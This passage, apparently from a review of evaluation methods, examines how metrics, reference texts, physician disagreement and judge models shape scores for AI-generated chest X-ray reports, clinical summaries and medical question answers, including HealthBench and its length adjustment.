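| BLEU-2 | −0.48 to −0.20 | −0.34 to −0.06 |

With only 40 reports per hospital, a correlation between about −0.31 and 0.31 could be due to chance. RadCliQ-v1 and RadGraph-F1 therefore had no clear relation to the error counts at any hospital. The task was hard because the faulty reports averaged only two to four errors each, which left little difference between good and bad ones. BLEU-2 tended to give better scores to reports with more errors, possibly because longer reports contain more unchanged text and more places for an error.

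After the references were rewritten, FineRadScore agreed better with the experts in five countries but worse in Saudi Arabia, where its correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues suggest converting both the reference and the output to one style before scoring. This would remove some accidental differences, but studies would also have to use the same rewriting model, and its mistakes would affect the scores.

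### A shared leaderboard and shared code

ReXrank, a public leaderboard for X-ray report generators, evaluates systems on common test sets with the same metrics. In September 2026 it listed 29 models that write the findings section and 9 that write both the findings and the impression. Its entries don't depend on each team's choice of test set or text processing, so it avoids most of the problems with copied scores.

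The leaderboard's default metric, RadCliQ-v1, had the highest median rate of reversals among the medical metrics that Jeong and colleagues tested, when they counted every change in order, including small ones. The leaderboard can't show whether its top model would still have ranked first if the radiologists had written more briefly.

Studies also report RadCliQ-v1 in different ways, which is easy to overlook. Because lower scores are better, many researchers publish the reciprocal, 1/RadCliQ, but Jeong and colleagues avoided this because the reciprocal becomes unstable when the original score is near zero. Taking the reciprocal of each report's score before averaging can also change which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 0.5 and 1.5 on two reports and another scores 0.9 on both. The second has the better average score, 0.9 compared with 1.0, but the first has the better average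 reciprocal, where higher is better, at 1.33 compared with 1.11.

RadEval is a free toolkit that collects many radiology metrics in one program, much as SacreBLEU did for one translation metric. Xu and colleagues, who built it, found that researchers had run BERTScore with different language models and settings, that versions of RadGraph-F1 disagreed about what counts as a match, and that RadCliQ was hard to reproduce. The toolkit includes statistical significance tests and the published outputs of several models, which users can rescore. It also corrects some metrics and offers GREEN with a smaller language model, so a GREEN score from RadEval may differ from one calculated with the original program.

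RadEval also had radiologists mark errors in 624 candidate reports, three for each of 208 references. It then used Kendall's tau to compare each metric's ranking of the reports with their number of significant errors. Here, a positive tau means that the metric tends to give better scores to reports with fewer errors. GREEN did best, with a tau of only 0.18, followed among the main metrics by RadCliQ at 0.11. RadGraph-F1 was close to zero, and CheXbert was slightly negative at −0.07.

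These figures pool reports on different patients, which can hide a metric's ability to compare two reports on the same X-ray. When Xu and colleagues compared reports on the same X-ray, GREEN's tau rose only slightly, to about 0.20. The same kind of comparison gives GREEN a tau of about 0.40 on ReXVal, an older set of 200 reports with error counts from six radiologists. A metric that agrees well with radiologists on ReXVal may therefore agree less well on other test sets.

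### Reducing the influence of style

CRIMSON's stability suggests that another remedy is to stop scoring normal findings. Radiologists differ greatly in how many of these they mention, and much of GREEN's greater sensitivity to style may come from counting them. CRIMSON still penalizes a system that calls a diseased lung normal, because the system has missed an abnormal finding. But it gives no credit for reporting normal findings, even when they matter. If a doctor orders an X-ray to check whether a procedure has caused a collapsed lung, the most useful sentence in the report may be that it has not.

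Stability alone isn't enough, either. CheXbert was also stable in the rewriting experiment, where it checked for only five conditions. But on ReXVal, it picked the report with fewer errors in only 59 percent of pairs, when guessing would get 50 percent. CRIMSON picked the better report in 77 percent of pairs and GREEN in 74 percent.

Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each output against several rewritten references and reporting how much the scores and rankings vary. If Libra led under every version, its lead could not depend on one radiologist's style. They have released 120 checked pairs from MIMIC-CXR, but a full evaluation would need many more. Other researchers may have trouble producing the same versions because OpenAI controls the model that wrote them. All the versions also share the original radiologist's mistakes. If that radiologist missed a nodule, a system that finds it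 may lose points.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, avoid this problem by scoring reports against the image, with no reference at all. Their method works in three steps:

- A vision-language model, which can read both images and text, looks at the X-ray and answers two opposite questions about each of 69 possible findings: whether it is present, and whether the chest is free of it. Combining the answers gives a probability, and a model that says yes to both questions ends up near 0.5. A second model describes the X-ray five times without being asked about any particular finding. If it mentions a finding often enough, the probability goes up.
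- A language model reads the report and records whether it asserts, denies or doesn't mention each finding.
- The metric compares the two, gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the reason for the X-ray, and divides the total by the highest one possible for that image, before a further adjustment for uncertainty.

If b is the probability that a finding is present, asserting it earns b − 0.75, denying it earns 0.25 − b, and not mentioning it earns 0. These are the scores before weighting:

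| Probability from the image | Report asserts the finding | Report denies it | Report doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.15 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.70 | +0.20 | 0 |

On ReXVal, RadRef scored the report with fewer errors as better in 73.1 percent of the pairs where it gave different scores, close to GREEN's 73.9 percent. But it gave both reports the same score in more than a third of pairs, and if each tie counts as half right, its agreement falls to 64.3 percent. It did relatively well on missed findings in a separate study of 100 X-rays, where its rankings on this measure had a tau of about 0.30 with radiologists' rankings, compared with 0.39 between the two radiologists.

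Schwartz and colleagues present RadRef as a complement to metrics that use references. Its main advantage is that a hospital could use it to monitor a system that drafts reports, when no radiologist's report exists yet. When used to compare systems, it relies on a model's reading of the image instead of a radiologist's, and the model's reading may be less reliable. Swapping the main vision-language model for another lowered agreement on ReXVal from 73.1 to 68.6 percent. A report generator built on the same model as the metric might also make the same mistakes and get credit for them.

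RadRef scores also depend on writing style. RadRef treats "lungs are clear" as a denial of every finding that the phrase rules out, so the wording of a normal finding should matter less than it did for GREEN. But a report earns points for correctly denying a finding and none for leaving it out. Radiologists who mention only abnormalities would therefore score lower than colleagues who read the image equally well but also list normal findings.

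### When style is part of quality

Banerjee and colleagues treat differences in style as medically irrelevant, so an ideal metric would ignore them. Jeong and colleagues partly disagree, because doctors at a hospital are used to reports in a certain form, and following that form may be part of what makes a report good. They advise hospitals considering a system to test it against references that follow local conventions. They also point out that a short, general reference can't confirm the details in a longer report, so testing fine detail requires detailed references.

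This is a good argument for local testing, and it means two hospitals could reasonably rank the same systems differently. It is a weaker defence of a general ranking based on MIMIC-CXR, because a hospital in Taiwan or Germany has little reason to prefer the conventions of one in Boston. It also doesn't justify the score of 0 in the GREEN example, because CheXagent's statement about the pleura was correct, even if a hospital that prefers short reports might find it unnecessary.

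Style may also be easier to change than accuracy. REREF changed how reports were written while almost always preserving their medical meaning, according to the radiologists who checked it. A hospital could choose the system that reads X-rays best and have a language model rewrite its reports in the local style, as long as someone checked the results. It would need separate scores for accuracy and style, because a less accurate system could get a higher combined score just for using familiar phrasing.

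## Summaries of patient records: when the expert and the model saw different information

In the chest X-ray experiments, the radiologist and the model were at least given the same image. A doctor who summarizes a patient's records may have very different information from the model, because the doctor has often examined the patient and read documents that the model never receives.

Researchers also use the doctor's text in different ways. Some score a model's summary by how closely it matches the doctor's, as Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues (2025) did with discharge letters from a German hospital in *Automated generation of discharge summaries*. Others have reviewers rate the doctor's summary alongside the model's, as Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) did in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*. Still others use no doctor's summary. In *Expert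 Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) had clinicians check each summary against its source letter.

| Study | Role of the doctor's summary | What the doctor had | What the model had | What reviewers had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganzinger and colleagues | Standard to match | The patient and the full record | Data from forms | The same data |
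| Golchini and colleagues | Rival | The patient and the record | Notes from an earlier hospital stay, and the patient's complaint | The same notes and complaint |
| Deschepper and colleagues | None | – | A letter | The same letter |

### Physicians and GPT-4o in the emergency department

Emergency physicians open their notes with a "one-liner", a single sentence that gives the patient's relevant history and the reason for the visit. Golchini and colleagues compared one-liners by GPT-4o with those that physicians had written during real visits to a San Francisco hospital.

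GPT-4o received the complaint that a triage nurse had recorded. It could also choose from up to seven notes, one of each type, from the patient's most recent hospital stay. The prompt included three physicians' one-liners from similar cases as examples, and a list of medical abbreviations, partly so that GPT-4o's style wouldn't give it away.

Twenty-one emergency physicians reviewed 99 visits, with one physician for each visit. The physician read the notes, saw both sentences in random order without knowing who had written which, and rated them from 1 to 5.

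| Criterion | GPT-4o | Physician | Difference (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 | 0.78 (0.50 to 1.07) |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.74) |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.88 | 3.21 | 0.67 (0.35 to 0.99) |

When asked which sentence they preferred, reviewers chose GPT-4o's in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose GPT-4o's 56.8 percent of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 46.4 to 66.7 percent, which includes an even split. The preferences are therefore much weaker evidence for GPT-4o than the ratings are.

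Some reviewers were much stricter than others. The standard deviation in strictness was about 0.65 to 0.80 points, so two randomly chosen reviewers would differ by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, about as much as GPT-4o and the physicians differed on accuracy. These differences between reviewers have little effect on the gap between GPT-4o and the physicians, because each reviewer rated both sentences in a pair and a strict one would mark both down. They matter more when comparing the 4.18 with a score from another hospital. Because each case had only one reviewer, we can't tell from the study how often a second reviewer would have preferred the other sentence.

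### Why the mismatch favours the model

The physicians had met the patient and heard the patient's account, and the reviewers couldn't confirm anything learned this way. One reviewer preferred GPT-4o's sentence because the patient was "not actually on oxygen". The physician may have been wrong, but notes from an earlier stay can't show whether a patient was on oxygen on arrival.

The mismatch can also lower a physician's score for completeness. Suppose the notes list a medicine, and the patient tells the physician that she no longer takes it. The physician is right to leave it out, but a reviewer who has only the notes sees an omission. GPT-4o avoided both problems because it worked from the same notes that the reviewers used to check its summaries.

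Information from the visit sometimes helped the physicians. One reviewer preferred a physician's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs, which would have led the reviewer to see the patient sooner. Still, Golchini and colleagues think the mismatch favoured GPT-4o overall, and they call the differences "likely upper bounds" on the advantage it would have if everyone had the same information. The ratings fit this explanation, since the gap was largest for accuracy, the rating that facts reviewers can't confirm would lower most. But physicians in a busy department also make real mistakes, which would produce the same pattern.

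To reduce the problem, the researchers dropped 12 of the 111 completed reviews because the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the triage nurse's. Reviewers might have marked these physicians down unfairly. However, a different complaint can also mean that the physician had found the real problem while GPT-4o summarized the record using the wrong complaint. Dropping these reviews may therefore also have hidden a weakness of the model.

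Golchini and colleagues suggest that future studies either give reviewers everything the physician knew or limit the comparison to facts in the notes. The choice depends on the study's purpose. Limiting the comparison shows how well a model summarizes what it receives. A hospital that wants to know whether the model's sentence could replace the physician's needs reviewers who know what the physician knew.

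### Matching a letter the model could not have written

Ganzinger and colleagues had Llama 3 draft parts of the discharge letters for 25 patients after pancreatic surgery. The model worked from forms, most of which a doctoral candidate had filled in from the patients' records. The researchers checked ten of the physicians' letters and found that only 54 percent of the text, measured in characters, was also in the forms. The rest may have come from handwritten notes, from parts of the record that the forms didn't cover, or from the physician's own reasoning.

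Llama 3's drafts scored 0.25 on ROUGE-1 and 0.06 on ROUGE-2. Missing information explains only part of these low scores. A draft that reproduced the available 54 percent word for word and added nothing would have a recall of about 0.54 and a precision of 1, for an F1 of about 0.70. Differences in wording and length probably account for much of the rest. The physicians' treatment sections averaged 2,047 characters, and Llama 3's averaged 886.

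The gaps in the data also caused errors. The forms didn't include the date of the patient's first visit, and in half of the cases Llama 3 gave the date of the first diagnosis instead. When the researchers supplied the right date, Llama 3 used it.

Five clinicians and medical students also rated five of the drafts by comparing them with the form data instead of the physician's letter. A draft that included everything in the forms could therefore get full marks for completeness even if it lacked nearly half of what the physician had written.

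Ganzinger and colleagues say their absolute ROUGE and BERTScore results are hard to compare with those of other studies because they used physicians' letters as references, whereas most other studies use the metrics to compare several models on the same text. Yet they also compare their human ratings with charts from another study and conclude that Llama 3 seems to fall between GPT-4 and Llama 2. The two studies had different raters and different patients, so this comparison is no more reliable than one between ROUGE scores.

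In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) asked six models to summarize the Russian records of 30 patients for radiologists who were about to interpret abdominal CT scans. They had no ideal summary to use as a reference, so they calculated ROUGE against the records themselves, which were between 2,000 and 4,600 words long. Because a good summary is much shorter than its source, it can match only a small share of the source's words, and a longer summary that copies more of them can score higher.

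The six models' average ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, all above Llama 3's 0.25 in the German study. The higher scores don't mean the six models wrote better summaries, because one study compared its summaries with a physician's letter and the other with the raw record.

Within the Russian study, the scores were more informative. ROUGE-1 scores put 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the radiologists' average relevance ratings, although Borisov and colleagues consider such metrics poorly suited to their task. Six models and 30 patients are too few to show that this would happen elsewhere.

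### Same information, different judgments

Reviewers can disagree even when they have the same text as the model. Deschepper and colleagues asked 31 clinicians the same questions about GPT-4o's summaries of 30 real discharge letters, altered to protect patients' privacy. The median Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians was only 0.36. They agreed well about layout, such as whether a required section was present, but less about whether the content was correct and complete. Agreement was lowest for the medication section.

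One reason may be that clinicians need different things from a summary. The radiologists in the Russian study disagreed about what they needed while the researchers were still defining the task. A radiologist who works mainly with cancer patients would want to know how many cycles of therapy a patient has had, but one who interprets routine screening scans wouldn't need this. Some radiologists wanted a list of the patient's medicines and others didn't. A summary's completeness score therefore depends on which specialists are on the panel.

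### Two meanings of "consistency"

SummEval defines consistency as factual agreement between a summary and the text it summarizes. Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, cite SummEval for this criterion but define it as "factual alignment with the reference". Their benchmark tests 62 methods on the abstracts of 1,000 biomedical papers, not on patient records. The references are the short highlights that the papers' authors wrote.

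The two definitions can give different results because the authors know their whole paper, while the models saw only the title and abstract. If an abstract and a highlight emphasize different findings, a summary can be entirely faithful to the abstract but match the highlight poorly.

In practice, Baumgärtel and colleagues followed SummEval's definition. Eight experts saw the highlights when rating coherence, fluency and relevance, and then saw the title and abstract when rating consistency. Their consistency scores therefore measure agreement with the source, whereas a team that followed the printed definition would measure something else under the same name.

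The benchmark's automatic metrics show how much this could matter. Several Mistral models ranked near the top for word overlap with the highlights. On metrics that check a summary against the abstract, simple methods that copy sentences and some older neural models ranked highest. A panel of three language-model judges ranked the 62 methods much as word overlap did (correlation 0.75), but its ranking was almost unrelated to the one from the abstract-based metrics (0.09).

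The panel's consistency ratings agreed with the experts' ratings, but the panel mostly rated overall quality, regardless of the criterion. On average, its ratings on a criterion correlated only slightly more strongly with the experts' ratings on the same criterion (0.87) than with their ratings on the other criteria (0.85).

Studies of clinical summaries also judge different kinds of error by different standards. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, defines a hallucination as a statement that doesn't follow from the source and an omission as something a medical professional would have included. If the professional knew more than the source contains, a model can be faulted for leaving out information it could only have guessed.

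### How common each design is

Comparison with a reference is the most common design. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024, of which 26 used automatic metrics. They list the references as follows:

| Reference | Studies |
|---|---|
| The original document | 18 |
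| Manually labelled data | 4 |
| Summaries by experts | 2 |
| Not stated | 2 |

"The original document" could mean the whole source, as in the Russian study, or a section that a doctor had already written. Twelve of the 30 studies generated the impression section of radiology reports, so many of them probably used the radiologist's own impression as the reference. Only seven studies checked the quality of their references.

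Twenty studies in the review used human ratings, but the review doesn't count how many of them rated a doctor's summary alongside the model's. Croxford and colleagues don't count such studies either, but they sort automatic metrics by whether they need a reference, and warn that metrics that need one are only as good as the reference.

A study can also score a model against a doctor's summary and have reviewers judge which of the two is better. Bednarczyk and colleagues list a 2024 study by Van Veen and colleagues among those that used experts' summaries as references. Reviewers in that study also compared the experts' summaries with those of language models, and Golchini and colleagues report that the models' summaries were as good or better in 81 percent of cases. If that is right, a model could lose points on the automatic metrics for differing from a summary that reviewers liked less.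 Bednarczyk and colleagues question whether the study's design supports its claim that models can outperform experts.

### What a study needs to disclose

Interpreting a score requires knowing who wrote the reference, what information the writer had and who the summary was for. Only 16 of the 30 studies in the review named the intended reader, and even a named reader may not fit the task. In a 2023 study by Helwan and colleagues, the stated readers were patients, but the model wrote the impression section of radiology reports, which is mainly for doctors.

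Bednarczyk and colleagues recommend that researchers report a summary's purpose, its intended reader and the documents the model received. Their list doesn't include what the reference's author knew. For the emergency-department study, it would be enough to state that the treating physician wrote the one-liner after seeing the patient, while GPT-4o and the reviewers had the triage complaint and notes from an earlier stay. Golchini and colleagues explain this, but couldn't say which notes the physicians had read because nobody recorded it.

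When the writer and the model had different information, researchers can also report how much of the reference the model could have known. Ganzinger and colleagues did this for ten letters by counting characters, which is a rough method because a diagnosis counts for no more than a polite phrase of the same length. It would be better for clinicians to mark which statements in the reference the model's input supports, so that researchers could score those separately from the rest.

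## Medical questions: physician-written answers and physician-written criteria

When a patient sends a question to an online doctor, the physician who writes the reference answer and the model usually both have just the patient's message and sometimes a photo. Physicians can still write different good answers, so some benchmark makers collect several physicians' answers to each question. Others ask physicians for a checklist of what a good reply should and shouldn't contain.

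### Several answers to one question

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well automatic metrics agree with medical experts. Its English questions are about skin problems, wounds and general health. Each skin and wound question has at least two answers from medical professionals. Experts rated models' replies to these questions as 0, 0.5 or 1, and could disagree with the reference answers. The general health replies and their ratings come from a 2017 TREC campaign. The table shows Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and the experts' overall ratings of individual replies.

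| Metric or judge | Skin | General health | Wounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| BERTScore (best match) | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

ROUGE-1 scores had almost no relation to the ratings of skin and wound replies. The model judges' scores tracked the ratings more closely, although BERTScore matched GPT-4o on general health. GPT-4o and Gemini had each written some of the skin and wound replies they scored.

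Yim and colleagues then varied the number of reference answers the judges saw.

| Judge and topic | None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, skin | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Gemini, skin | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, wounds | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gemini, wounds | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Each extra reference answer helped on wound questions, but on skin questions nearly all the gain came from the first. Yim and colleagues suspect that the reference answers for skin questions vary too much. If three dermatologists suggest different diagnoses, a reply can agree with one and contradict the others. The judges' English instructions didn't explain how to score such a reply, while the Chinese instructions allowed full marks for a complete reply that agreed with at least one reference answer.

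A single reply's score can also depend on the choice of reference answers. One patient had a wound on the sole of the foot that had healed and then reopened. A model advised keeping it clean and covered, reducing friction and seeing a doctor if it got worse. DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, found no incorrect advice but gave the reply 0.5, because the reference answers also suggested that it might be a corn or a plantar wart and gave treatments for them. The reply would probably have scored higher if the physicians had given only general advice.

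### Scoring a physician against other physicians

For the wound questions, Yim and colleagues also scored one physician's answer against the other two physicians' answers, as if a model had written it. They compared the results with GPT-4o's scores against all three physicians' answers.

| Measure | Physician, English | GPT-4o, English | Physician, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
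| BLEU (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.86 | 0.975 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the physicians on every automatic measure, but the human experts rated the physicians higher. The comparison isn't quite fair to the physicians, because they had two references to match and GPT-4o had three. SQuAD's estimate of human performance had the same problem. The human figures may not be comparable either, since the physicians' figure is the share of colleagues' answers that an expert found acceptable, while GPT-4o's is probably an average rating. Still, the experts accepted nearly all of the physicians' answers, while the model judge gave them only 0.55 in English, so the physicians would fail if a hospital required a score of 0.8 from this judge.

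GPT-4o's human scores of 0.86 in English and 0.66 in Chinese aren't comparable, because the English raters judged quality for themselves while the Chinese rater checked whether replies were consistent with the reference answers. The language and the raters also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the different criteria.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores replies against physician-written criteria instead of a reference answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. A language model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

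Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the scoring formula for HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 conversations based on clinicians' work:

score for one conversation = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

The benchmark score is the average over conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose someone writes, "I twisted my ankle yesterday and it's swollen. What should I do?" A physician might write these criteria:

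| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to get an X-ray if the person can't put weight on the foot | 8 | Yes |
| Recommends rest and ice | 5 | Yes |
| Asks whether the person can walk | 4 | No |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Yes |
| Tells the person to keep running on the ankle | −8 | No |

The reply earns 16 of 20 points and scores 0.80. If it also told the person to keep running, it would score 0.40. Word overlap can't penalize a dangerous sentence this way. A reply can meet the checklist's criteria in any wording, and it loses no points for leaving out a bandage that one physician happened to mention.

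The judge still has to decide whether the reply meets each criterion. Suppose the reply says, "If you can't put weight on it, get an X-ray." One physician might think this covers the question of whether the person can walk, while another might want the reply to ask directly. The reply scores 1 under the first reading and 0.80 under the second.

### How often physicians disagree

OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians had agreed were important. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each of which was one criterion applied to one reply in one conversation. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

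HealthBench's physicians judged the criterion met 77 percent of the time, so two physicians who marked at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of cases. Correcting for chance agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.37, close to the median of 0.36 among Deschepper and colleagues' clinicians. RoSE's fact checkers had a much higher kappa (0.75), probably because many HealthBench criteria ask whether a reply handles something appropriately, such as an emergency or an uncertain diagnosis, which is harder to decide than whether a fact is present.

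Borgohain and Mariathas also divided the variance of the judgments, counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Which physician judged | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 81.8% |

The remainder, which they treat as inconsistency in the physicians' judgments, also includes real differences between replies. If the physicians agreed on every case and half of the replies met each criterion, the physician and criterion shares would be zero and the remainder would be 100 percent.

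Their other figures give a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement. Pairs of physicians disagreed on about 22 percent of cases. For yes-or-no judgments, the average variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the total, including the 2.4 percent that comes from some physicians being stricter than others. That leaves more than 20 of the remainder's 82 percentage points for real differences between cases.

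In a separate analysis of whether physicians disagreed, rather than what they decided, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking habits lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting a few bad criteria or excluding a few unusual physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Since 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two physicians, most disagreements were one against one, and the data can't show which view most physicians would have taken.

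### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, so Borgohain and Mariathas could compare disagreement rates on 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only medical uncertainty that more information wouldn't resolve | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
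| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without it, so 28.0 percent gives odds of 0.39 and 13.2 percent gives 0.15. Missing context raised these odds 2.55 times, while true medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Physicians can agree that a good reply should admit the evidence is unclear, but when the patient hasn't said whether she can walk, they may disagree about whether the reply should ask or cover both possibilities.

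Benchmark makers could reduce some disagreement by adding the missing facts to their conversations, but the labels explained only 3.4 percent of the variation. The study also compared different conversations instead of adding information to the same ones, so those with missing context may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Adding the facts would also change the test, because real patients leave things out, and a model that detects this may be more useful than one that answers well only when it has all the facts.

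### GPT-5's three scores

OpenAI originally reported a HealthBench score of 67.2 for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) lists GPT-5 at 63.1 before a new length adjustment and 57.7 after it. OpenAI had recomputed older models' scores with an updated implementation of HealthBench. OpenAI also warns that it tests the latest versions of earlier models, so part of the drop from 67.2 to 63.1 may come from a change in GPT-5 itself.

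OpenAI introduced a length adjustment for HealthBench scores because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. A model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters its average reply runs over 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if its average is under 2,000.

| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
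| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 falls from first to last, and the other four stay in the same order. The replies and the judge's decisions are the same in both columns, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the adjustment. OpenAI's reason for making it is sound, but the penalty is an average, so a long reply loses the same number of points whether its extra paragraphs contain a necessary warning or padding.

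The penalty also differs between versions of the benchmark. It is 1.47 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Professional, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard (a set of difficult conversations), and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus (which uses only the consensus criteria). Length apparently matters much less when the checklist contains only a few important items.

### Different judges for the same benchmark

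Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports scores on both benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The next table lists these scores alongside those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5, unadjusted | GPT-6 Astra, unadjusted | Claude Opus 5, adjusted | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 67.1 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
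| HealthBench Professional | 73.4 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 64.7 |

Opus 5 leads on the unadjusted scores and Astra on the adjusted ones, but neither order is reliable. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, OpenAI's judge for HealthBench Professional is GPT-5.4, and nobody has measured how much higher or lower Claude Opus 4.8 would score the same replies. The length penalty is also a problem because OpenAI estimated it by running its own models at different levels of verbosity, and a Claude judge may reward length more or less than OpenAI's does. The adjustment is large here. If Anthropic used the same penalty, it implies that Opus 5's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged about 6,600 characters, twice as long as Astra's.

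Other researchers may use yet another judge without intending to, because Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the benchmark, uses GPT-4o mini by default.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for TietAI, a company that built a medical system called MDIA. They measured some of these effects on HealthBench Professional:

- MDIA scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- In 115 of the 525 conversations, the user asks a follow-up question. A common evaluation program passes only the last message to the system, which might be "now give me a table" with no mention of the topic. Passing the whole conversation raised an earlier version's score from 0.610 to 0.660 with a Gemini judge.

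They report that MDIA beat OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians by 3.7 points, 0.627 to 0.590, a margin they say is within the range of chance. They also note that OpenAI hasn't documented how it passed follow-up questions to its system. A more basic problem may be that the two scores were calculated differently. The scoring formula they give has no length adjustment, but the 0.481 they list for GPT-5.4 matches OpenAI's length-adjusted figure of 48.1, not its unadjusted 51.9. If ChatGPT for Clinicians' 0.590 is also adjusted, they compared MDIA's unadjusted score with an adjusted one. MDIA aims for replies of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, so adjusting its score for length could remove up to about 3 points of its lead.

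Even a developer's own scores can change after publication. OpenAI released its Astra results on September 3, 2026, and corrected the HealthBench scores on September 22 because it had misconfigured the evaluation, so anyone who copied the earlier scores has incorrect figures.

### Successors in 2026

OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. The length-adjusted scores fit this view. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, they rose from 57.7 to 58.3 on HealthBench and from 46.2 to 64.7 on HealthBench Professional. Disagreement among physicians could produce such a ceiling, because a better reply can't reliably earn points if judges disagree on whether it meets the criteria, but OpenAI's scores alone can't confirm this explanation. Other benchmark makers are adopting the newer test, and *InclusionMed*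 (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, includes it with the length adjustment.

Several other new benchmarks use physicians' criteria, but with different rules.

| Benchmark | Where the criteria come from | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| *ClinConsensus* | Physicians curate them for 2,500 Chinese cases | Exactly 30 criteria per case, with two models as judges |
| *MedRealMM* (2026) | A model drafts them from a physician's real reply, and physicians request changes until they are satisfied | Includes limits on length |
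| *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) | Clinicians derive them from a model answer | Weighted criteria, each covering one point |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) | Clinicians or language models write them for clinical notes | Positive weights only, with partial credit |

Scoring rules can change a score as much as the choice of judge. If all the weights were positive, the reply that tells someone to keep running on a swollen ankle would still score 0.80, unless the checklist included points for avoiding harmful advice.

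Two of these benchmarks start from a physician's answer, so their checklists can leave out whatever it left out. If the physician didn't think of an X-ray, the criteria may not include one unless a reviewer notices the omission. *MedRealMM*'s reviewers can ask for missing items, unlike UniSumEval's crowd workers.

### What criteria settle and what they leave open

A checklist is a better standard than a single reference answer when a patient's question has several equally good answers. In the wound experiment, experts accepted nearly all of the physicians' answers, but those answers scored poorly when compared with one another. With a checklist, all of them can get full marks, dangerous advice can lose points, and readers can see which criterion an answer failed.

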